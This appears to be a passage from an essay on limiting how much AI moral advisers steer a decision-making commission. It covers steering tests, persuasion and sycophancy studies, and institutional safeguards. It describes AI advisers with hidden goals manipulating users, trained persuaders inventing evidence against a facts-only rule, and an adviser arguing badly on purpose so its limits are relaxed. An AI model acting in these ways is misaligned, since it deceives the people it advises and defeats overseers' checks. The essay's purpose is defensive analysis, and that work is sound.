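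The blogger therefore wants AIs eventually to make most high-stakes decisions themselves, but only after people have strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. Before then, the AIs should also be good at philosophy, consistent, willing to revise their values, and have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, and people should spend a period making decisions in consultation with them. The blogger answers the complaint that this takes power from people by saying that, on some plausible views, the quality of decisions matters more than who makes them, and that voters already hand decisions to representatives.

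If people do ignore unwelcome advice, restricting the adviser makes the problem worse, because a page of facts is easier to ignore than a good argument. But the chess comparison assumes that the AI is better at moral philosophy than the people it advises, which is the hardest thing to establish. Everyone knows that Carlsen is better than a beginner because he wins, and moral philosophy has no equivalent of winning. The blogger suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs have surpassed the best humans. A sufficiently persuasive AI could convince them that it had, even if its conclusions were mistaken.

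The essay also suggests handing over power only if AIs from several companies agree on what to do. This would help against a company that built its own interests into its AI, but less against a moral error that the systems shared. The blogger adds that people should be able to reverse an early hand-off, though that safeguard is weak if the AIs can persuade people not to use it.

### Citing only arguments that people have published

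One compromise between a page of facts and an open conversation is to let the adviser cite a moral argument only if a person published it before a fixed date. Under this rule, an adviser could have cited Peter Singer's drowning child argument in 1973, the year after he published it, but could not have come up with the argument itself in 1971.

Limiting the adviser to published arguments keeps out those an AI composes to suit a particular reader, and published arguments have already faced human critics. The adviser should also have to cite a published reply with each argument. Singer's paper includes one that he takes from Henry Sidgwick and J. O. Urmson. If moral rules demand too much, people may stop obeying them, so a society that tells everyone to give away whatever they don't need might end up with less giving and more murder. Singer answers that what people find too demanding depends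 partly on the standards around them. A member who reads the argument, the reply and Singer's answer learns more than she would from the comparison alone.

The rule does little to prevent selective citation. Philosophers have published arguments for most conclusions, and an adviser can search them for the one most likely to persuade this commission. The procedure for drawing studies at random would help, although the staff would find it harder to decide which arguments qualify. The adviser should also quote the original passage, because its summary could improve the argument. The cutoff date has to be early enough to exclude work that AI wrote or suggested, since otherwise an adviser could give its argument to a human author and cite the publication.

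Published arguments also fit the commission's choice only roughly. The child in the pond is certain to drown without help, while Programme B addresses a 1% chance a century away. The members would have to work out for themselves what the pond implies about such a risk, which would be good practice in the abilities Hills describes.

### Asking questions only

Another option is an adviser that asks questions and never answers them. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) proposes an assistant that would ask users what they mean by a word, why they believe something, and whether they have noticed that two of their statements contradict each other. The full design also supplies facts and practical advice. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that technology can improve people morally only if it strengthens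 their ability to decide for themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer the Socratic design to one that issues recommendations, because people have to do the thinking.

Questions can still provide a great deal of moral help, including thought experiments. In *Child in the pond*, Singer teaches the drowning child case by asking his students what a person should do, then asking about the ruined shoes and being late for work. The students reach the conclusion about the child themselves. But the rule does little to restrain an adviser, because one that wanted to steer people would know where its questions lead, as Singer does. A question can even imply a verdict, as in Landes, Voinea and Uszkai's example of asking someone whether she is sure she wants the steak instead of the vegan pizza. Lang doubts that any Socratic AI could be neutral, since something has to determine which questions it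 asks.

The staff could take that choice away by writing a fixed list in advance, which software would put to every member about both programmes:

- Would you judge differently if the people affected lived next door?
- Would you judge differently if the harm were happening today?
- Would you judge differently if nobody else could help?
- Would you judge differently if you had to cause the harm instead of allowing it?

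For Bengal, the questions about neighbours and other helpers nearly reproduce the pond thought experiment. For Programme B, the question about timing makes members consider whether they would let a thousand people die to remove a 1% risk that a million others will die this year. Someone who would do that but would not fund B learns that the delay matters to her and can ask herself why. The list would miss any feature its writers had not thought of, and an adviser that could identify the missing question could not ask it. Still, the list probably does more of what a thought experiment does than any other option that leaves out the adviser's own arguments.

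### The strongest case for every side

The commission could also let the adviser argue, but only if it makes the best case for each programme in the same number of words. The members would get thought experiments and new considerations, and could weigh a vivid picture of one programme against a vivid picture of another. They would also see the best objections to whichever programme they preferred, which a one-sided adviser would leave out.

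The adviser could cheat by writing a weaker case for the side it opposes. Suppose a full-strength case moves opinion by 10 points and a weakened one by 6. If the effects cancel, members end up 4 points closer to the side the adviser favours, compared with 10 if they read only the case for that side. Using two systems from different developers, each instructed to win for one side, would leave less room for this. Members who already support a programme could also read several drafts of the case for it and choose the best.

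Equal length is not always fair either. Singer's pond example took 49 words, and someone who thinks that distance or the number of other helpers matters would need many more to explain why. A tight limit favours the side with the better image, so the limit should be generous, perhaps a page or two. Equal space also suggests equal merit, even when one side has very little to offer, so it might help to tell the members how many published arguments the staff found for each side.

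Somebody must also decide which positions get an advocate. If the commission hears only from advocates for programmes A and B, neither has any reason to mention that it might do better to split the money or wait a year. On a question such as how much future deaths should count, every discount rate is a possible position, and whoever picks two of them to present has already settled part of the debate.

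## Testing a restricted adviser before relying on it

Nearly every restriction leaves some room for steering, and nobody can tell how much by reading the rules. The commission's staff could measure it before the members rely on the adviser. They would recruit people to choose between Programmes A and B and divide them into four groups. With the restrictions in place, one group would use a copy of the adviser secretly instructed to favour A, the second a copy secretly instructed to favour B, and the third a neutral copy. The fourth group would decide without an adviser. Everyone would then mark their choice on a scale from 0 (certainly A) to 100 (certainly B).

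The gap between users of the pro-A and pro-B copies estimates how much steering the restrictions let through. If the pro-B group averages 54 and the pro-A group averages 51, the estimate is 3 points, even if every answer was short, accurate and properly cited. The neutral group shows roughly where people end up when nobody has told the adviser to take a side. If that group differs from people who had no adviser, the adviser may have a slant of its own, or it may have taught them something.

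The staff should also give the same opposite orders to two unrestricted copies. If those copies don't produce a gap either, the test is too weak to show anything. The copies may have ignored their orders, for example, as GPT-5.2 usually did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories.

The closest existing test concerns moral judgement. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one copy of GPT-4o deontological principles and another utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the copies. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations in how deontological their judgements were and by almost 1 in how utilitarian. A second experiment, with 274 people, added a group with no adviser.

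Neither copy was restricted, so these are the effects a restriction would have to reduce. Participants in the second experiment also rated 11 proposed policies, such as mandatory vaccination, that they had not discussed with the AI. The deontological copy appeared to make people less willing to support these policies by shifting their moral views toward deontology. A commission that tests only the choice between A and B would miss side effects like this.

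### How many people the test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ points at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation of their answers. With σ = 25 and δ = 3, this is 2 × 7.85 × 625 / 9, or about 1,090. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

| Gap to detect | People per group | Total for four groups |
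|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 98 | 390 |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 4,360 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 39,200 |
| 0.5 points | 39,200 | 157,000 |

The first experiment by Lyu and colleagues could reliably detect only differences between groups of at least 0.45 standard deviations, or about 11 points on this scale. Asking people for their opinion beforehand reduces the number of participants needed. If their first and final answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts that number by about half, to roughly 560 per group to detect a 3-point difference.

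Failing to detect a gap doesn't show that there is none. If the two groups of 1,090 have equal results, the true gap could be about 2 points either way. The staff should therefore decide in advance the largest gap they can tolerate, and pass the adviser only if the upper end of the estimated range is below that limit. With a limit of 3 points, an adviser that steers nobody would pass about 80% of the time.

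A 1-point gap would hardly matter to nine commission members, but it could matter a great deal if millions of people consult the same adviser. If their opinions follow a bell curve centred on 50, with a standard deviation of 25, a one-point shift moves about 1.6% of them across the middle, or 160,000 people out of ten million. The biases of many different human advisers would partly cancel out, but a single AI adviser can push everyone the same way.

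A small average effect can also come from a large effect on a few people. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. About half of them barely moved, while the rest moved a lot early on and then moved partly back. A 3-point average gap might mean that one person in ten moved 30 points, so the staff should look at the whole spread of answers.

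### Choices, subjects and countries

The test should also include a decision with something at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such studies at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as promoting a risky investment, and afterwards people could stake part of their bonus on their choice. A comparison group read equally one-sided information cards.

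The AI influenced people more than the cards did on finance and public policy, but mostly not on health. Results for Indian participants differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. An adviser that passes a test on flood defences with British volunteers might therefore fail a test on hospital budgets or with volunteers from another country.

Akbulut and colleagues also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy studies, the tactics appeared in 30% of the AI's replies when it was told to use them and in 9% when it was given only the hidden goal. Both versions influenced people about equally. Searching transcripts for manipulative language is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people choose.

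In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep, and the researchers randomly designated one book in five as sponsored. Without influence, about 20% of people should choose a sponsored book. When a chatbot promoted the sponsored books, 55.5% of people chose one, even when the books had an explicit label. The staff could use the same method by randomly assigning each copy of the adviser one of several small projects to promote, then counting how often people pick that project.

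### Two trials of protections for users

Two trials from autumn 2026 tested ways to protect people from a persuasive AI without limiting what it could say. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with an AI instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that these systems can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48% (plus or minus about 11 percentage points). Also telling people which side the AI would argue made no detectable further difference.

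The reductions were small in absolute terms, at 1.8 points in the experiment with 1,992 people and 3.2 points in the one with 1,216. In the second experiment, the general warning's effect was barely distinguishable from chance, which shows why the steering test needs so many people.

Orchinik and Rand had the AI argue against each person's starting view, unless that view was near the middle. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time anyway, so some of the movement towards the AI's side was probably not persuasion. Comparing people who saw the warning with people who didn't removes this problem, since both groups drift in the same way. In the steering test, staff can avoid the problem by assigning people to the two copies at random, whatever their first opinion.

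*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports the other trial. Its 488 participants asked an AI for advice on subjects such as managing money, and the AI secretly steered them towards a harmful goal, such as taking high financial risks. For about half of them, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, labels marked each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the phrase that applied the pressure and showed the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

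People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal, and people with them moved 3.3 points, 78% less. The standard deviations of these shifts were 25.0 and 22.6, so the figure of 25 in the sample-size calculation is realistic.

However, the labels were unusually accurate because they came from the AI's own plan for each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, their AI classifier hardly agreed with human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. An adviser with hidden aims would not reveal its plan, so labels in real use would probably achieve less than the nearly perfect ones in this trial.

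Neither trial included an adviser that was meant to help. A warning that halves the influence of all advice protects people from steering but also halves the benefit of good advice. If the commission wants to combine a warning with its restrictions, the staff should also show the warning to users of the neutral copy and check whether they still learn as much.

Training people might be more selective than restricting the adviser. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants trained by role-playing as an AI system had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by one. They still gave to a charity in the scenario the researchers considered ethical, and those who were persuaded to donate gave more than untrained donors.

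### Repeated use and later follow-up

A one-hour test can't show what happens when people use an adviser for months. An experiment by Jones and colleagues gives one reason to worry. Students learned the right answer after every puzzle, and an AI that was right on the first four puzzles persuaded 80% of the students who disagreed with it on the first and 95% on the fourth. On the fifth, it argued for a false answer to 24 students who felt unsure, and 96% accepted it. The staff could imitate this by having one copy of the adviser give honest advice for several weeks before it starts to favour B.

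Two studies offer models for longer tests. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four rounds of persuasive conversations with AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes an experiment run with OpenAI in which people talked to an AI every day for a month. The researchers chose at random whether participants discussed personal matters, other matters or anything they liked.

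Small shifts can also add up when an adviser answers many related questions. Suppose each of twenty answers moves people half a point towards B. A test of one answer would need 39,200 people per group to detect this shift. If the shifts add up in full, the twenty answers together would create a 10-point gap, which a test could detect with only 98 people per group. The staff should therefore test the adviser on the whole series of questions it will handle.

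Detecting an effect months later is much harder. A 3-point gap that shrank as much as the AI's effect did in the debater experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues would be under half a point, and detecting it would take about 50,000 people per group. Some participants also drop out, as 34 of the 160 people did in the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues. A follow-up that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the effect has disappeared.

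Changes in moral views may also fade more slowly than changes in political opinions. Two weeks after the conversations, the two groups in that experiment still differed by 0.5 standard deviations on deontological judgements and 0.7 on utilitarian ones. A chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) persuaded people to judge acts more strictly or more leniently, and both effects lasted at least two weeks, though the strict version had only 26 participants. The commission's staff could follow up with people after two weeks and again after six months to see whether the gap shrinks.

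### Why a pass doesn't cover a stronger persuader

The steering test's main limit is that it measures only the persuaders that take part. A large gap shows that the restrictions fail, but a small gap shows only that these copies couldn't get past them. A later model might still do so, however many participants the test has. The adviser might also have hidden aims and argue badly on purpose so that the staff relax its restrictions.

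A model that is only instructed to persuade may also be far less persuasive than it could become with training. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical cases from London's central criminal court. A larger model played the juror, and the prosecutors were rewarded for raising its belief that the accused should be convicted. One prosecutor raised a sceptical juror's belief from 10% to 59% before training, and from 10% to 96% after it.

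The prosecutors were supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence, but nothing enforced this. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The commission's adviser may likewise follow a facts-only rule in its instructions, then break it once somebody trains it to win. Before testing the two copies, the staff should train them to steer people while obeying the restrictions, and should enforce the restrictions with software.

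The staff can also repeat the test with each new generation of models. If the gap between unrestricted copies keeps growing while the gap between restricted copies stays at 1 point, the restrictions are probably responsible. If both gaps grow together, the staff should expect the next model to steer people further. Either trend could change with a later model.

### Letting a strong model steer a weak one

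Researchers cannot yet test safeguards against a superhuman persuader, but they can create a similar difference in ability by pairing a strong AI model with a much weaker one that stands in for people. *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions* proposes training the stronger model to steer their conversations towards outcomes the researchers choose in advance, then seeing which safeguards stop it from succeeding.

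The proposal warns that the stronger model might win with strange inputs that confuse only a machine. The experiment by Wei and colleagues may contain a mild example. Their trained prosecutors picked up phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which might work on an AI juror that reports its belief as a number but would probably puzzle a human one. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), a model trained to persuade one AI model also persuaded others it had not encountered in training, but its success might depend on something that AI models share and people lack.

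When AI models imitate people, their simulated opinions also change differently from real ones. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in Britain for their views before and after reading online comments, and had six AI models imitate each person. The simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but by less, and the models incorrectly predicted which comments people would find convincing. The models had to be given each person's starting opinion because they couldn't predict it from personality and background.

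Moore and colleagues built a better stand-in for people, which explicitly tracks several related beliefs and adjusts them after each message. An AI judge rated its behaviour about as humanlike as real people's (81 out of 100, against 80), while an ordinary model scored about 64. The choice of stand-in also changed which persuader looked strongest, so a ranking from one stand-in may not hold for people. *DiPS* (2026) reports a similar problem with AI agents that urge residents to evacuate. Simulated and real people agreed to leave at similar rates overall, but for some characters the most effective method differed between the two groups.

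These experiments can still reveal weaknesses in a restriction. If a strong model limited to five citations can reliably steer a weaker model towards either programme, the staff can read the transcripts to see how, then try the same selections on human volunteers. They can also train increasingly capable persuaders and check whether the restricted ones keep getting more persuasive. But the size of the effect on the weaker model is little evidence of its size in people, and even if the weaker model resists, a tired or flattered person might not.

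### When to stop using the adviser

The staff should write down the conditions for stopping before the commission starts to use the adviser, because anyone it has persuaded may see no reason to stop. They should switch it off if any of these things happens:

- A new test puts the upper end of the steering gap above the agreed limit, or the developer changes the model and nobody has tested the new version.
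- Members accept wrong answers that the staff have planted among the real ones, without checking them.
- The clerk or the second search system keeps finding omissions that favour the same programme.
- The adviser gives different answers to the same question depending on which member asks.
- Someone tries to get around the limits, for example by consulting an unrestricted copy at home or pressing the staff to allow longer answers.

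The last sign comes partly from *Anti-Superpersuasion Interventions*, which recommends removing testers from their jobs within 24 hours if they try to evade limits on their conversations with a new model. It also recommends that one person be able to withdraw a model in less than a minute. For the commission, that person should be someone who never consults the adviser.

A label or warning on the screen is no reason to continue after one of these signs. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface that points out manipulation could make people feel safe continuing when they might do better to leave. Switching the adviser off doesn't undo what it has already persuaded people of, so the members should reopen any decision they have made with its help since it last passed a test, starting with those they can still reverse.

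## Whether people would keep using a restricted adviser

A commission member can still ask an unrestricted adviser about Programme B on her phone at lunch. The restricted adviser is slower, because a clerk has to check its citations and the staff choose its studies by rolling dice. It is also less pleasant to use and less complete, since it can't offer a new argument or a telling comparison. People trust answers more when they come with citations, but an unrestricted adviser can cite sources too.

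Users who find the limits annoying may switch to another adviser or consult one in secret. Providers may loosen the limits to keep these users, and groups that accept limits may lose out to groups that don't.

### Which assistants people prefer

The closest evidence on switching concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same AI model. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to flatter, and one had no special instructions. In a separate test where a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default version.

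Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI that either took their side or didn't. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging AIs, then asked which they would most like to keep talking to.

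| Experiment | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain | Accuracy-first against default | Satisfaction 3.76 against 4.41 out of 5; trust 3.73 against 4.26 |
| Cheng, Lee and colleagues | Flattering against non-flattering | Quality ratings 9% higher; stated likelihood of using it again 13% higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Free choice of three | 54.6% chose the flattering AI (33.3% would by chance) |

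People who chose the flattering AI said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

These results are less discouraging for a restricted adviser than they look. About 45% of the people in the last experiment preferred an AI that didn't flatter them. Naveed and Fain's two flattering versions scored no better than the default, which already agreed with users a good deal, so a developer may gain little by adding more flattery. Their instructions changed the AI's tone as well as its accuracy, and people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. A warmer manner might keep more users, but flattery is one of the tactics a restriction should keep out.

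People will also keep using an AI they like less if they have another reason to. In a three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants had twelve conversations about personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI. Those given the flattering AI felt better understood, but dropout rates did not differ detectably between the groups. A $10 bonus for finishing probably helped keep participants in the study.

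### How providers loosen their limits

OpenAI's release of a flattering ChatGPT update shows how one provider responded when users preferred a less careful product. In April 2025 the company tested several updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on small groups of users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, people preferred one of the updates and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it flattered too much. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the good results with users, a decision it later called "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users soon complained of absurd praise, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the launch.

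That August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Some users found it cold and protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The goals he linked to included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Customers can now pick a friendlier personality.

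Most users eventually accepted the change. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o each day when OpenAI announced its retirement in early 2026. Some of them tried to build their own copies. By then, though, OpenAI had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm to the newer models, and the figure leaves out anyone who had already moved to a rival.

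A provider could also remove a limit without deciding to. Companies often test a change by giving two versions of a product to different users. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that companies mainly judge these tests by how many users come back, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less closely tied to earnings. Suppose a provider caps its adviser's replies at 50 words, then tests a cap 20% higher and adopts it because more users return. If this happens six times, the cap rises to about 150 words.

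The rough curve from the debater experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that each increase in the cap would add about 0.7 points of persuasion, if the number of claims grows in step with the words. That is too little for a test designed to detect a 3-point gap. All six increases together would add about 4 points, roughly what the original cap had removed. The staff would notice only if they compared each new version with the first one instead of the previous one.

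### The debate over tools and agents

Writers on AI risk debated a similar problem in 2012. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised a research group that worried about AI escaping human control. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the institute had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". His example, posted for discussion in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he could, but has no goal of its own, and a driver can ignore the route it displays. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed that it had not addressed the point clearly in writing.

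A restricted adviser is a tool of this kind as long as nothing in it chooses words for their effect on the reader. A comment in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* proposes that a tool works out its answer separately from how to present it. Without that separation, a system told to get rid of a patient's disease might send him a false, terrifying diagnosis that drives him to suicide, because his death would also end the disease. Google Maps shows the same route however the driver is likely to react. Fixed templates for an adviser's sentences would impose the same separation.

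In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that AIs that act for themselves will outcompete tool AIs, which only compute and leave people to approve and carry out every action. He expects tools to be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable, because agents can learn from the results of their actions and don't have to wait for a person at each step.

*Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the answer may be to let the AI act, because a good plan uses all the resources she has and the AI may be the most powerful of them. This applies to an adviser that is allowed to write plans, but much less to one that can only supply a figure or a citation.

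The economic part of Gwern's argument looks right so far. AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them, as *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, points out. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented a personal agent that suggests ideas and helps people towards their goals without waiting for a request. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly. Some weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

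OpenAI released a rival, Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month, and opened it to those paying $20 on December 2 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once she approves.

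An adviser that writes one word is much cheaper to run than an agent, which could have helped it compete, but that advantage is shrinking. Forlini reports that OpenAI estimates one of its newest models costs about a seventh as much as its earlier top model on harder everyday tasks.

Muse and Dots mostly run errands, so their popularity is weak evidence of whom people would consult on a moral question. Tools and agents can also coexist, since an agent that books a trip still needs a map. The agents matter to the commission because a member who has one no longer has to look for unrestricted advice. An agent that reads her email and calendar could offer to help her prepare for the vote on A and B.

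The company behind the agent may also profit from what she chooses. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do. Meta plans to keep Muse free for most people and take a share of what they spend through it, according to the Ukrainian news report *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). The e-book experiment showed how effective a chatbot can be at promoting sponsored products.

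### Rival groups and private advice

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people who distrust AI will work more slowly and lose out to people who trust it. Suppose two regional commissions compete for a $10 million grant, and both use an AI adviser to prepare their applications. If both advisers are restricted, or both are unrestricted, each commission can expect $5 million. If only one is unrestricted, its commission can expect $8 million and the other $2 million. Each commission would give up to $1 million to avoid the risk that an unrestricted adviser steers it. Each therefore does better with an unrestricted adviser whatever the other chooses, although both would be better off if both used restricted ones.

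| This commission's adviser | Rival's adviser restricted | Rival's adviser unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | $5 million | $2 million |
| Unrestricted | $7 million | $4 million |

Each commission does better with an unrestricted adviser, whatever its rival does. But if both use one, each gets $4 million instead of the $5 million they would get with restricted advisers. The body awarding the grant could prevent this by requiring both to use restricted advisers, if it could check that they did.

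The choice between Programmes A and B is different because nobody else can make it before the commission does. Taking three weeks to decide matters little when the disaster is a century away. So a body with sole authority over a decision can accept a slow adviser much more easily than a company, an army or an election campaign can.

The individual members of a nine-person voting body are harder to control than the body itself. If each has a 20% chance of privately consulting an unrestricted adviser, there is an 87% chance that at least one will, and one changed vote can reverse a 5–4 decision. According to the essay, many legislative staff already use AI to summarise bills and prepare for debates. It also describes a Canadian politician who ran against job losses from AI while someone on the campaign used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions on Reddit.

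Members may not report such use accurately even if they try, just as the volunteers in *LLMs as Oracles* underestimated how often they had asked for judgements.

### Limits on advice that have lasted

In American federal criminal trials, an expert witness may not tell the jury whether the defendant had the state of mind the crime requires. Congress added this rule in 1984, after a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity. A psychiatrist can still describe an illness and its symptoms, but the jury must draw the conclusion.

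The rule lasts because the judge controls what jurors hear, the limit applies to both sides, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to object when an expert breaks it. Jurors also risk punishment if they look for information elsewhere. In 2012, a British court sentenced a juror to six months in prison for researching a defendant online. Courts probably catch only a few of the jurors who do this.

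Experts can still come very close to stating a conclusion they are forbidden to give. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), a woman caught driving drugs across the border said she hadn't known they were in the car. The Supreme Court held that an agent could testify that most couriers do know. The jury could easily infer from this that she knew, though the agent had not said so. An adviser limited to facts could imply a verdict in the same way.

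The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills before the US Congress would cost, has avoided policy recommendations since its first director, Alice Rivlin, set that policy in the 1970s. Both parties gain from an office whose figures they can quote against each other, and Congress uses those figures in its own budget procedures. Members can also read think-tank reports, but another organisation's estimate does not normally count when someone objects that a bill breaks the budget rules.

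Congress can get around the Congressional Budget Office by changing what it asks the office to estimate. In 2025, Senate Republicans measured their tax bill against a baseline that assumed expiring tax cuts would continue. The office estimated that the bill would add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years by the usual measure, but reduce them by several hundred billion by the senators' measure. Both estimates followed from their assumptions, and the senators chose which one to use.

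Limits that depend on professional duty alone seem weaker. Genetic counsellors have traditionally explained risks and options without telling patients what to do. In 1997, Susan Michie and colleagues studied recorded consultations and found that the counselling was not uniformly neutral. When a patient alone with a counsellor asks "what would you do?", neither of them has a reason to object to an answer.

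### Contracts, laws and company rules

A public body could write the limits into its contract and pay the provider a fixed fee. The provider's income would then depend less on whether members enjoy using the adviser, although the body may not renew the contract for an unpopular product. The contract would also have to cover the body's other software, which may include an AI agent. OpenAI, for example, has switched on its Dots agent by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organisations.

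Some government buyers want fewer limits. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* quotes the US defence secretary's January 2026 plan to "make all appropriate data" from military computer systems available to AI.

A law can bind every provider at once, but popular software can lead legislators to change it. In 1999, a federal court in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and other legal documents, ruling that it amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature exempted such software, as long as it clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court then lifted the ban. A law against moral argument by AI would affect far more people, and in many countries it would raise questions about free speech.

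Goldhaber hopes that developers will give advisers a "fiduciary attitude", meaning that they advise people in their considered interests, as a good trustee does, even though the average user might still prefer flattery. A legal duty of this kind works best when a client can show that bad advice cost her money, but someone whose adviser talked her into a mistaken view of future people would have trouble proving any loss. Goldhaber also worries that trustworthy advisers may take much longer to build than merely clever ones.

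Companies can also restrict their own models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. An adviser that followed the code would leave a question unanswered if it couldn't answer within its word limit.

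That would deal with a model that evades its limits, but it would not stop a company from relaxing them. The draft covers only Microsoft, which can rewrite it, and a user whose task fails can take the task to a competitor. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027, so it is still unknown how many failed tasks customers will tolerate.

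### Where a restriction could hold

Judging by the courts and the budget office, the commission would need someone other than its members to decide whose advice counts, and the same limits should apply to supporters of A and B. Each side should see everything the adviser says, so that somebody with a reason to complain will notice a breach. The provider should earn the same whether or not the members like its product. A commission could arrange this fairly cheaply, because it meets in one place, keeps a record and makes few decisions.

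Someone deciding alone how much of her income to give away has none of these protections. She can change advisers in seconds and nobody will object. A restriction would last only if she wanted it, like a website blocker she installed herself. Some people did prefer a neutral or challenging AI, which suggests some demand for such limits, but she could remove hers just when she most wanted to hear an argument.

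Even a well-run commission may end up restricting only the adviser it uses in meetings. Suppose each of its nine members starts with a 50% chance of voting for B, and a month of privately discussing the question with the same unrestricted adviser raises that to 60%. If they vote independently, B's chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% before the first meeting. The restricted adviser then supplies a page of accurate facts, which the official record lists as the basis for the decision. Outsiders might trust the result more than if the commission had openly used the unrestricted adviser.

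Courts deal with a similar problem by questioning potential jurors about what they have already heard, and judges sometimes move a trial away from local publicity. The commission can't replace its members so easily. Its staff could ask each member to write down a view when the question first arises and another just before the first meeting, and to list any advisers consulted in between. If seven of the nine had moved towards B and all seven had used the same adviser, the staff could invite someone to make the case for A before the vote. The staff would still have to rely on members to name the advisers they had used.
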